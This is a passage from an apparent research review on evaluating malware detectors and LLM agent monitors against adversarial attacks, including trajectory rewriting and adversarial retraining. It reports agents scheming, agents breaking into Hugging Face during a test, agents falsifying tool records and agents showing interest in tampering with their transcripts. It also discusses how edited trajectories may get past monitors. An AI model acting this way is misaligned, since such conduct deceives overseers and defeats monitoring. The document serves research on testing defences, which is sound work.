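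Digregorio and colleagues call the 89% a lower bound, because some of the failures may come from ordinary variation. The arithmetic supports this only weakly. If a certain call appears in any given run with probability p, and the change has no effect on it, it causes a false failure only when it appears in all five original runs and none of the five later ones. The probability of that is p⁵(1 − p)⁵, which is at most 1 in 1,024, when p is 0.5. Even at that maximum, a sample would need about 120 such calls, all varying independently, to fail 11% of the time by chance alone. A lasting change in conditions is a more plausible cause of false failures. For example, if a server went offline between the two batches, all five later runs would miss the same calls.

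The test is also lenient in two ways that could inflate the 89%. If the malware sent stolen passwords in only four of the five original runs, that call is not on the reference list, so the test would miss its disappearance. And a call that happened in every original run counts as preserved if it happens in just one of five runs afterwards. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 89%.

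*PhantomCall* measures the distance between two runs as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of calls into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If two runs of 200 calls differ by 10 edits, their distance is 0.05. The researchers ran each original twice and each changed sample once. They set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the distances between the two runs of each original. A changed sample passed if its distance from the original was below the threshold.

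Of 1,706 changed samples, 147 (8.6%) failed the check. In 64 of these, the sequence of calls differed too much from the original's. The other 83 made fewer than 20 calls, although both runs of the original had made at least 20. The share that passed ranged from 86% to 97%, depending on the detector and its threshold.

Running each original twice provides the control that the Android audit lacks, but the threshold is lenient. The researchers set it separately for each combination of detector and false positive rate, usually from a pool of 300 samples. Only one or two of those samples lie above the 99.5th percentile, so the most erratic samples determine how much the others are allowed to change. If the threshold came out at 0.4, a sample that normally behaves the same way on every run could lose a third of its calls and still pass.

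*PhantomCall* also left out every sample whose original made fewer than 20 calls in either run, because a few differences look very large in a short sequence. That is reasonable, but it means the results, including the 8.6%, don't cover malware that does little in a sandbox.

Which samples researchers exclude can matter more than the test itself. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) compared VirusTotal's behaviour reports from before and after the malware was modified, and found that all 6,037 samples in its dataset still worked. But the researchers had first removed the samples that did not work, which made up more than 90% of the original collection. This implies that they started with over 60,000. The paper does not make clear whether the removed samples already failed to run before they were modified, as old malware often does,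 or whether the modification broke them. The exclusion is harmless if they already failed, but if the modification broke them, fewer than 10% of the samples still worked afterwards.

The tests and exclusions differ too much for these attacks to be ranked fairly by their functional rates. *Adversarial Binaries* (2025), a survey of attacks that alter executable files, lists inconsistent verification that the files still work as one reason the attacks are hard to compare directly.

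### Correcting an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacked samples that the detector misses. Scano and colleagues multiply it by the functional rate to discount samples that no longer work.

One example is AdvDroidZero, an Android attack from 2023. On one dataset, it got 84% of apps past the Drebin detector with up to 40 queries. In the trace test, 28 of 50 apps (56%) kept their behaviour. The corrected rate is 0.84 × 0.56 = 0.47, so a little under half of the attacks evaded the detector and still worked.

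The paper reports 48%. Its corrected figures for all four detectors on that dataset are one point higher than a functional rate of 56% would give, and are consistent with 57%. Rounding may be the reason, since Scano and colleagues describe the 28 as an average over two datasets.

A difference of one percentage point matters little compared with the uncertainty from testing only 50 apps. If 28 of 50 pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true functional rate runs from about 42% to 69%. Multiplying both ends by 0.84 gives a corrected success rate between about 36% and 58%. If the average covers 50 apps from each dataset, the range narrows to roughly 39% to 55%. Either way, the sample is too small to show whether more than half of the attacks were real.

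The apps that never reached the trace test are a further complication. Only 66 of AdvDroidZero's 100 apps passed the basic test, yet 42 of the 50 in the longer test ran without a fatal error. That would be very unlikely if Scano and colleagues had drawn the 50 from all 100. They must have drawn them mainly from the 66, which means the 56% leaves out the apps that failed earlier. If the 84% counts those apps as successes, the corrected rate should be 0.84 × 0.66 × 0.56, or about 31%. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this correction applies.

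Multiplying the two rates also assumes that apps which evade the detector are just as likely to work as apps which don't. Suppose 84 of 100 apps evade and 56 of 100 work. If evasion and function are independent, about 47 apps do both, but the actual number could be anywhere from 40 to 56. It would be low if heavy changes both fool the detector and break the app. It would be high if the attack stops as soon as an app evades, because the apps that evade easily would then have few changes and the ones that are hardest to get past the detector would have the most.

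Researchers can avoid the assumption by testing function only on samples that have already evaded the detector, as *PhantomCall* did. In that paper, 85% of attacks evaded one detector set to a 1% false positive rate, and 97% of the evading samples it tested kept their behaviour. About 82% of attacks therefore both evaded the detector and kept their behaviour, provided that the samples *PhantomCall* left out for making too few calls held up equally well.

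The assumption is also unnecessary when every sample evades detection. Every sample from the repaired 2020 attack did, so its corrected success rate equals its functional rate. With 32 of 50 apps working, that rate is 64% (95% interval about 50% to 76%). With 38 working, it is 76% (about 63% to 86%).

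## What would preserved function mean for an agent's trajectory?

A researcher can run a modified app to check whether it still steals contacts, but a rewritten trajectory may describe commands that no agent issued and outputs that no computer returned.

Running the agent again won't tell a tester whether an edited trajectory was a fair test, because the second run may produce a quite different trajectory. Huo and colleagues point out that the same test can lead to different tool calls on each run, and that current testing tools give little support for replaying a run exactly. Mirto and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour depends on outside services, changing data and other people's responses, which testers can't keep constant.

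*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests monitors and reports that adversarial conditions lowered detection. Judging the result of a test that uses rewritten trajectories requires checking whether each record still shows the harm, whether the environment could have produced that record, and whether an agent would plausibly act that way.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 synthetic trajectories for testing models that judge agents' safety, includes a case that helps to separate these questions. A user asks an agent to pay $150 to a supplier, Acme Vendor Solutions. The agent looks up the supplier, finds that the account belongs to a different company, and pays anyway. If a rewriter changes the name on the account to match the supplier's, the agent's actions stay the same but the harm is gone. If the rewriter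 adds a confirmation of the account from a tool that cannot confirm accounts, the environment could not have produced the record. If the rewriter makes the agent explain at length that the payment is probably fraudulent and then pay for no reason, the harm remains, but it is hard to believe that an agent would behave this way.

A monitor's failure to flag an edited trajectory is only weak evidence of a flaw in the monitor if the edit removed the harm or if the environment could not have produced the record. If the only doubt is whether an agent would act that way, the failure still reveals a weakness, though not how often it would matter.

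### Does the record still show the harm?

A label of "still unsafe" has to depend on what the agent did, which may differ from what it told the user. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), a comparison of automatic judges, notes that an agent may give an apparently helpful answer alongside an unsafe tool call, and that it may correctly refuse in the middle of an attack.

Researchers usually treat human labels as the standard, so it matters how often the labellers agree. *LPS-Bench* (2026) and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) each had two people label every trajectory in a sample. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labelled the safety of single actions. *AgentBoundary* (2026) asked people to score the risk of an agent's tool calls on a four-point scale.

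| Work | What people labelled | How often two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Whole trajectories, with a written safety criterion for each case | 97% (210 of 216) |
| *AgentBoundary* | Risk of tool calls | 91.5% |
| *AURA-Eval* | Single actions | 89% (all three agreed on 70 of 84) |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Whole trajectories, judged against stated limits on the agent's authority | 80% (128 of 160) |

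The spread may reflect how much the labellers had to decide for themselves. A criterion written for a specific case leaves less room for opinion than a general question about whether the agent respected its limits. The table can't prove this, because the trajectories also differed. But the question asked clearly matters, since people labelling for *AgentBoundary* gave the same score for helpfulness only 49.6% of the time.

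Some trajectories have no single right label. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight samples, four because the user's request was unclear and four because more than one label was defensible. A monitor's verdict on such a trajectory is poor evidence for or against the monitor.

The tester also has to decide whether the same harm must survive or any harm is enough. *ATBench* counts wasteful spending as unsafe, so if any harm is enough, a theft could become a few unnecessary fees and still pass. Requiring the same harm is a harder rule to apply. When three researchers independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories from the collection, they matched its final label for the type of harm 84.7% of the time, but for the type of failure only 67.3% of the time. A tester who requires the same type of failure would throw out some valid trajectories because labellers disagree.

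### Checking the final state

If the agent acted in a test environment, a program can inspect that environment afterward to see, for example, whether a file is gone or a payment went through. This is quick and repeatable, but somebody has to write a check that anticipates every result.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the checker had rejected an acceptable result, and in the other seven the task was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The benchmark WorkArena, which checks particular records in business software, had no wrong verdicts among 24, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 10%. In five of the 150 cases,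 the released record didn't contain enough evidence to decide whether the verdict was right.

Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how often a checker passes a run it should reject. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines such runs, in which the agent reaches the right outcome but breaks rules on the way, and calls them corrupt successes. On simulated retail tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time by outcome alone, but only 58% when it also had to follow the proper procedure. For a Mistral model, the rate fell from 68% to 16%.

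This matters even more for safety, because the final state alone doesn't show whether the user approved a deletion. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, describes a similar gap in AgentLeak, which tests whether groups of agents leak private data. Audits of the final output alone missed 41.7% of the violations, because agents also leaked data in messages to each other.

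### Could the environment have produced it?

The easiest checks concern form. *ATBench* used software to confirm that each tool existed and that each call had the required arguments. A language model then judged whether each trajectory was plausible, and two of five reviewers read each one. Three researchers also rated samples for realism, giving the tools' replies an average of 4.13 out of 5. But the replies were simulated, and the ratings can't show that a real system would have sent them.

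*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a convincing reply can be from a correct one. It gave seven language models the exact state of a software environment, a tool call, and the tool's source code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change to the state. It then compared their predictions with the results of running the code. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something.

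Someone reading only the reply would miss many of these errors. In calls that made three or more changes, four of the models gave an exactly correct reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. In a rewritten trajectory, for example, the confirmation of a bank transfer might be word for word what the bank's software would send, while a balance check five steps later still shows the old amount.

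The test was strict because the models had to match every field, including timestamps that nobody could predict without running the code. They also answered without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. Even so, a tester shouldn't accept a simulated reply just because it looks right.

A more direct check is to execute the recorded actions. The tester restores the starting state, runs the tool calls in order, and compares the replies with those in the record. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal applications, checked its simulated tools this way. For each of 50 real interactions with the workplace app Lark, the researchers worked out the state that preceded it, loaded that state into the simulator, and compared the simulator's replies with the real ones.

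This works only if the record contains enough information to restore the starting state and the test environment behaves like the real one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a task can run in a simulator whose tools or workflows differ from the real ones. Li, Fung and colleagues give the example of ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools. Only 68.8% of the failures it found proved to be real-world risks. Of the 40 benchmarks in their survey, five used the two most realistic kinds of environment, containers and live systems.

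### Would an agent plausibly act that way?

This question is the hardest to answer by reading, because an agent's behaviour can depend on details that look minor. Hopman and colleagues, whose work Li, Fung and colleagues summarise, tested whether agents would scheme (covertly pursue goals of their own). Removing a single tool lowered the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Someone reading a rewritten trajectory has little chance of noticing that such a change has made the behaviour unlikely.

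Raters scored the plausibility of the attacks and risks in *ATBench* at 4.07 out of 5, but they could only compare the trajectories with their own idea of what agents do. Its developers acknowledge that the simulated users tend to put all the background into one request, while real users often write shorter ones. They also warn against assuming that its trajectories are distributed like those of deployed agents.

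Testers can avoid much of the problem by putting an agent in a test environment, instructing it to do something harmful, and recording the trajectory. The environment's responses are then genuine, at least for that environment, and an agent actually took the recorded actions. The testers still have to check whether it did any harm, since it may refuse or fail. An agent that misbehaves on instruction may also act differently from one that does so unprompted, so this method gives only a partial answer.

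### When a language model does the labelling

Testers often use a language model as the judge because they have thousands of long trajectories to label. For *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions, Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels on 269 of 300 trajectories (89.7%). The researchers finalized the manual labels after inspecting the disagreements case by case, which may have raised the figure. The judge for *LPS-Bench* matched 202 of the 210 labels on which both human labelers agreed (96%), and the judge for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* matched 109 of 128 (85%).

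Results are worse on harder material. On *ATBench*, GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe trajectories, but nearly a third of the trajectories it flagged were safe. Accuracy also depends on the type of question. The judge for *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, made no errors on questions about taps and swipes, but was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on questions such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. Whether a rewritten trajectory is still harmful is usually a question of this latter kind.

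A judge's average accuracy on one set of trajectories may also not hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The paper cautions that length alone may not explain the drop.

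The same thing could happen when testers measure a judge on original trajectories and then use it on rewritten ones. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of the unsafe originals and 90% of the safe ones. After rewriting, 600 of 1,000 trajectories are still unsafe, but the judge now recognises only 70% of them. It labels 420 of the unsafe trajectories and 40 of the safe ones as unsafe, or 46% of the total. The usual correction assumes that the judge's accuracy hasn't changed:

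(0.46 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.45

The tester would therefore report that 45% of the trajectories were still unsafe, when the true figure is 60%.

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of the trajectories under test. In the example, people might check 100 of the 1,000 and find 18 unsafe trajectories that the judge called safe and 4 safe ones that it called unsafe. Each error represents about ten in the full set, so the tester adds 180 to the judge's 460 and subtracts 40, which gives the correct 600. In one of their simulations, the usual correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points for some agents, while random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. The method treats the human labels as correct, so it can't remove human errors.

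Audits are especially important when the monitor, like the judge, is a language model. If the two share a blind spot, the judge may also miss the harm in a trajectory that got past the monitor. The tester then discards that trajectory as invalid, and the monitor looks stronger than it is. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the data that Ameur and colleagues cite, the judges' verdicts were correlated even among trajectories with the same true outcome and similar length, and two of the judges used the same underlying model.

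### What a real incident leaves behind

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what evidence a real case can produce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

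The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had exact times. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% of all transcripts contained some tool records that the agents had falsified in small experiments. A real trajectory can therefore include a reply that the environment never sent, so an impossible reply doesn't prove that a tester invented the record.

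Three investigators had six days on site. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify most of the material, and checked some of the work by hand. METR reports that one of these agents missed a large amount of data for an early draft of a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a deceptive action without making clear that the action was deceptive.

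The labels also depended on how the investigators framed the question. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other kinds of tampering. METR thinks the lower figure is probably an underestimate. Even with real transcripts and expert investigators, there was no ready-made set of correct labels for testing a monitor.

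### Where the comparison with malware weakens

Malware researchers have an enormous supply of real samples, but confirmed unsafe trajectories are scarce. Li, Luo and colleagues note that real trajectories can be expensive, sensitive or unsafe to collect. The Hugging Face incident produced more than a thousand transcripts, but the agents were working on the same benchmark and communicating with each other, so the transcripts amount to far fewer than a thousand independent examples. Ignoring such connections can be misleading. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. An analysis that treated every task as independent wrongly found a difference between systems in 18.8% of the simulations, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped the tasks by project.

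Testers have few real cases to compare synthetic trajectories with. Malware researchers can check whether their modified samples resemble what criminals actually send, but a developer can't make that check for the worst kind of agent behaviour if it has appeared only in constructed tests.

Malware also has a human author with a purpose, which gives researchers a natural standard for preserved function. An unsafe trajectory may have no such author. The agent may be the adversary, an outsider may have misled it, or it may have made a mistake. In another case from *ATBench*, an agent marks a patient as positive for COVID-19 even though the system returns a conflicting negative result and warns that nobody has verified the change. Nobody intended harm, so the tester has no purpose to preserve and has to define the harm by its consequences.

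Mistakes like this are common in tests. Li, Fung and colleagues report that in OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark that uses real software tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of safety-vulnerable tasks even when the prompts were harmless. An agent that has made a mistake usually has no reason to disguise it. The unedited trajectory would therefore be a fairer test of the monitor than one rewritten to look less suspicious, which would add deception the agent never attempted.

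AI developers have more control than antivirus companies, which can't redesign the malware they face. A developer often controls both the agent and the monitor, and can record the agent's reasoning, save the state before each action, restrict the agent's tools, or retrain it. Better records would make it easier to check whether a rewritten trajectory could have happened. But a developer that builds the agent, the monitor and the judge from related models may give all three the same weaknesses.

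A language-model monitor has no fixed list of features like Drebin's. It reads the whole text, and the same fact can affect its verdict differently depending on the wording and what came before. The theorem that can rule out attacks on a simple malware detector is therefore of little practical help here. A developer can't calculate the lowest suspicion score that any valid rewriting could reach, and can only report how the monitor did against the attacks people have tried.

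## Does retraining on simulated attacks make a detector safer?

A developer whose detector misses some attacks can add them to the training data and retrain it, which is called adversarial retraining. This usually makes the detector much better at catching the type of attack it was retrained on. Retraining is far less certain to protect against other types, and it often causes more false alarms.

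### Attack, retrain, repeat

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) run adversarial retraining as a loop. They modify malicious samples from a detector's training data to evade it, add the modified samples to that data, still labelled malicious, and retrain the detector. They repeat these steps against the retrained detector until the attack finds no new evasions or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

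One round of retraining is rarely enough, because the retrained detector has different weaknesses. Suppose a malicious file scores +2.0 and the detector flags anything above zero. Feature A, which is common in harmless files, lowers the score by 2.5, and feature B lowers it by 1.8. The attacker adds A, and the file passes at −0.5. After retraining, A lowers the score by only 0.5, so adding A leaves the file at +1.5 and the detector flags it. But if the attacker adds both A and B, the score falls to −0.3 and the file passes again.

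Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim of such training as a formula:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a sample's features, y is its correct label, θ is the detector's adjustable settings, and L measures how wrong the detector is. The inner part looks for the change δ, from a permitted set S, that makes the detector most wrong. The outer part chooses the settings that minimize the average, E, of this worst-case error. The result depends on S. The detector isn't trained against real attackers' changes that S leaves out, and it learns to flag samples that do no harm if S includes changes that would break the malware.

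Retraining on more attack samples does not always make a detector harder to fool. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) gave neural networks one extra round of training with 20, 100 or 250 attack samples. Small additions made some networks harder to fool, but larger additions raised the misclassification rate again, to as much as 79%. Networks trained on equal parts malware and harmless samples improved only with 250 attack samples.

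### Can cheap attacks stand in for real ones?

Real attacks take much longer to produce than simulated ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed PGD, a standard attack that follows the classifier's gradient and changes only the feature values, at 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, which edits Windows program files and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work, took 45.3 seconds per example. Producing 1,500 examples would therefore take three seconds with PGD and almost 19 hours with AIMED. If retraining on simulated attacks improved a detector as much as retraining on real ones, nobody would need to spend the extra time.

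To find out, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise Windows malware. They applied four attacks to 1,500 malicious files and retrained the detector separately on each set of results. The attacks were PGD, AIMED and two versions of MoEvA2, which searches for useful feature values by a process modelled on evolution. One version of MoEvA2 was restricted by rules about valid files. For example, the total number of imported functions could not be smaller than the number of functions listed.

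| Examples used for retraining | Accuracy on AIMED's attacks | Accuracy on unmodified files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.25% | 90.60% |
| PGD | 76.83% | 90.60% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 75.35% | 90.71% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 75.75% | 90.60% |
| AIMED | 95.24% | 91.20% |

Only retraining on the real attack helped. When the researchers raised the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000, accuracy against AIMED stayed flat. They conclude that if such examples don't help at a small scale, they never will. That is a strong claim to base on a fourfold increase, but nothing in the results suggests that a larger increase would have helped.

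The PGD examples may have failed partly because they exploited another model's mistakes. A random forest has no gradient to follow, so the researchers computed the examples on a separate neural network. But MoEvA2 needs no gradient, and its examples did no better. They also satisfied every constraint on feature values that the researchers had written down, so satisfying known constraints was not enough to make an example useful.

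The same team got a very different result for botnets, networks of hijacked computers that a detector tries to recognise from their traffic. The realistic attack was FENCE, which changes traffic features but keeps them consistent with one another. On one dataset, the original detector caught none of FENCE's examples, but it caught all of them after training on either PGD or FENCE. On two other datasets, either kind of training raised the detection rate from 85% and 71% to 100%.

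On the Virut dataset, training on PGD also reduced the detector's performance on ordinary traffic less than training on FENCE did. Performance fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with PGD and to 71.9 with FENCE, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But FENCE simulates a real attacker less closely than AIMED does, because it produces feature values that should correspond to possible traffic, whereas AIMED produces program files.

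In text classification, training on unrealistic attacks gave partial protection against realistic ones. The researchers trained a small language model to classify film reviews, tweets and news articles. Their unrealistic attack put wrong letters into important words, and their two realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms. On offensive tweets, accuracy against one synonym attack, TextFooler, was 12% without this extra training, 19% after training on misspellings and 43% after training on TextFooler examples. Generating four times as many misspelled examples brought no lasting gain.

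Training on TextFooler also helped against the other synonym attack, raising accuracy on tweets from 18% to 45%. This is better evidence of general protection than the malware result, because the 95.24% comes from testing on the same attack used to generate the training examples. But the two text attacks work in much the same way, and even the best-trained model got more than half of the attacked texts wrong.

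### Direction and size

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by comparing the direction and distance that each attack moves a sample. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To measure size, they divide the distance moved by the sample's distance from the nearest real example that the classifier correctly assigns to the attacker's target class, so a value of 1 means the two distances are equal.

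In the malware experiment, the unrealistic changes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.39 with AIMED's, and their relative size was about 0.02, compared with 42 for AIMED's. Training on them therefore exposed the detector to small changes in mostly the wrong directions. In the botnet experiment, the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 and the sizes were much closer. On the dataset the researchers examined in detail, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from a particular network port.

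The text results fit this pattern less well. The misspelled and synonym-swapped reviews and tweets had similarities of about 0.9 and nearly equal sizes, yet training on the misspellings gave only partial protection. The researchers attribute this to the misspelled examples clustering in a smaller region than the synonym examples. So training examples can match a real attack in direction and size but still miss much of the region it covers. With only three applications to compare, this explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

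### Robust against which attack?

Tong and colleagues studied detectors of malicious PDF files. Their main real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a document and uses a sandbox to check that the malicious behaviour survives. They used 40 malicious files for retraining and another 100 for testing, and measured robustness as the share of test files that EvadeML failed to get past the detector.

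SL2013, a detector that classifies PDFs by the structural elements they contain, had a robustness of 16% before retraining. (Earlier researchers had reported 0% because of an error in EvadeML's feature extraction.) After ten rounds of retraining on EvadeML, its robustness was 96%. The attack began to fail noticeably only after the sixth round, so a developer who had stopped early would have thought retraining much less effective.

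The researchers then replaced EvadeML with a simulated attack that changed feature values directly. It looked for values x that minimise

f(x) + λ c(x_M, x)

where f(x) is the detector's score, x_M is the original malicious sample, and c is the cost of the changes. For features that are either present or absent, c is simply the number of features changed. If λ is 0.005, a change is worthwhile whenever it lowers the score by more than 0.005. A smaller λ gives a stronger attacker who makes more changes.

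Retraining on this simulated attack raised SL2013's robustness against EvadeML to only 62%. For Hidost, a newer version of the same detector, retraining on the real attack raised robustness from 2% to 98%, while retraining on the simulated one raised it to 70%. Testing only with the simulated attack would not have revealed this gap.

The result also depended on what the detector measured. PDFRate uses a document's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. Retraining on the simulated attack raised its robustness from 2% to 100%, slightly above the 96% it reached when retrained with EvadeML. A variant of PDFRate, which recorded only whether each feature was zero, resisted EvadeML every time without retraining.

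Retraining on real attacks gave the best protection against EvadeML, or close to it, but that protection often failed when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks. Most of the retrained detectors that had become robust against EvadeML caught nothing from MalGAN, an attack that uses neural networks to choose which features to add. Several also did badly against an attack that inserts malicious code into a harmless PDF. A developer who had tested only with EvadeML would have expected almost complete protection.

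One qualification to the 0% results is that the researchers did not build MalGAN's samples as working PDF files. They treated the attack as realizable because it only adds features, and an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a file. But the attack that inserts code into harmless PDFs exposed the same weakness using real files, 376 of which had shown malicious behaviour in a sandbox.

### What the attacker cannot change

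The simulated attack was flawed because it could switch off any feature, including the one that recorded the code doing the damage. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. They found eight among SL2013's 6,087 features, seven among Hidost's 961, and four among the 135 in the version of PDFRate that records only whether each feature is present or absent. Some conserved features record the malicious script, and others record parts of the document that the script needs in order to run.

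Conserved features are not necessarily the ones that best separate malware from harmless files. Malicious PDFs may often lack an author's name, for example, but an attacker can easily add one. When the researchers used a standard statistical method to pick SL2013's eight most useful features, only three were conserved. Finding the other conserved features required knowing what makes the malware work.

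The researchers repeated the simulated attack with one extra rule: the conserved features had to keep their original values. Everything else could still change.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on simulated attack | Simulated attack with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, present-or-absent features | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

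The extra rule also reduced the damage to ordinary detection, especially at low false positive rates. Without the rule, some of the "malicious" training examples described files with no working malicious code, and a detector that learns to flag those will probably flag harmless documents too.

Detectors retrained this way also did much better against unfamiliar attacks. They caught every MalGAN sample, whereas most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML caught none. Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack that hid the conserved features by exploiting a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction. A detector that relied on those features alone caught nothing, but one that used them only as a constraint during retraining still caught 98%. The constraint kept the training examples realistic without making the detector depend on just four features.

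Choosing the conserved features takes some care. When the researchers fixed only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013 reached 100% but Hidost reached only 53%, worse than with no fixed features.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds a similar idea into the detector. It relies on features that an attacker cannot change at will, and combines a preprocessing step with a maliciousness score that never falls when its inputs rise. If an attacker can only raise those inputs, adding material to the malware cannot make it look safer. A practical version learns what attackers can do from example attacks, so its protection depends on how complete those examples are.

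### Why the two studies agree

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only a real attack helped their Windows malware detector, while Tong and colleagues got their broadest protection from a simulated one. The tests differed, however. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained and tested their detector on the same attack, AIMED. When Tong and colleagues ran the equivalent test on SL2013 and Hidost, retraining on the real attack also worked better than retraining on the plain simulated one. Simulation had its large advantage when they tested against attacks not used in retraining, which Dyrmishi and colleagues did not do.

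The simulated attacks were also quite different. PGD moved the Windows samples a very short distance, and MoEvA2 changed only features that describe how often each byte value occurs. The simulated PDF attack could switch almost any feature on or off and was designed to make each file look as harmless as possible, so it covered far more of what an attacker might do. MoEvA2's examples also obeyed rules about valid files, but they all fell within the same small part of the feature space.

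Good training attacks therefore have to keep whatever makes the malware harmful and vary widely in everything else. A single real attack is harmful but may not provide enough variety.

*REPLICANT* supports this with two real attacks that could make the same changes to Android apps. One used the method of the 2020 Android attack, which always picks the change that looks best at that moment. The other learned by trial and error and tried many different sequences of changes. After 15 rounds of retraining on the more varied attack, seven detectors missed on average 9.9% of its samples and 16.3% of the 2020 method's. After retraining on the 2020 method, they missed 35.6% of that method's samples and 62.4% of the varied attack's.

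Retraining can fail even against the attack that supplied the examples, though the averages don't show this. One detector retrained on the 2020 method still missed every sample that method produced. The average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, also fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month after retraining on the varied attack.

### Protection that wears off

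Attackers also find new methods. *REPLICANT* simulated this by withholding half of the possible changes during retraining. Detectors retrained on the varied attack missed 8.7% of samples when the attacker was limited to the changes used in retraining, and 91.3% when it could use the full set. The miss rate rose because the attacker's options had doubled and the retraining had covered only the old ones.

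Ordinary malware changes as well. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used Windows malware from 2024 in which 27% to 50% of each month's families were absent from the previous month's data. Developers update detectors to keep up, but an update can undo earlier retraining on simulated attacks.

*REPLICANT* compared several ways of maintaining detectors over three years of new Android apps. Monthly updates used 400 recent samples.

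| How the researchers maintained the detectors | F1 score over three years | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining or updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Retraining on attacks at the start only | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Retraining at the start, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Retraining at the start, with attack samples in the monthly updates too | 49.0 | 0.6% |

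Ordinary updates helped the detectors recognise new malware but weakened their resistance to attack. Including attack samples in every update preserved both abilities. A low attack success rate is not enough to show that a detector works well, since the detectors in the third row resisted the attack almost perfectly but performed poorly on new malware.

The 0.6% is probably optimistic because the attackers stayed fixed for all three years, while a real attacker could study each updated detector and adapt. The earlier figure of 9.9% comes from attackers with full access to the retrained detectors, so it is a better guide to what a determined opponent might achieve.

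Li and colleagues also found that retraining a detector on one kind of attack didn't reliably protect it against another. Their detector turns a program file into an image and classifies the image. PGD, which could alter every pixel slightly, got past the original detector every time. MalGuise, which edits the program itself, succeeded 13% of the time. Retraining on MalGuise attacks cut their success rate to 5%, or to 3% with a more compute-intensive version of the retraining, but PGD still succeeded every time. Retraining on PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise.

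Retraining could fail even against a stronger version of the same attack. A detector trained on small PGD changes missed 2% to 5% of attacks of that size on average, but about 70% when the permitted changes were four times as large and the false positive rate was 2%. Such changes will rarely leave a working program, so this failure matters less in practice than it might seem, and the MalGuise results are better evidence about real attackers.

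The more compute-intensive version of MalGuise retraining applied the attack to older malware as well as to recent samples. It improved robustness by two points but reduced detection of unmodified malware by 32% to 44%. Each monthly update took 18.4 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for the original detector.

### Training on records of behaviour

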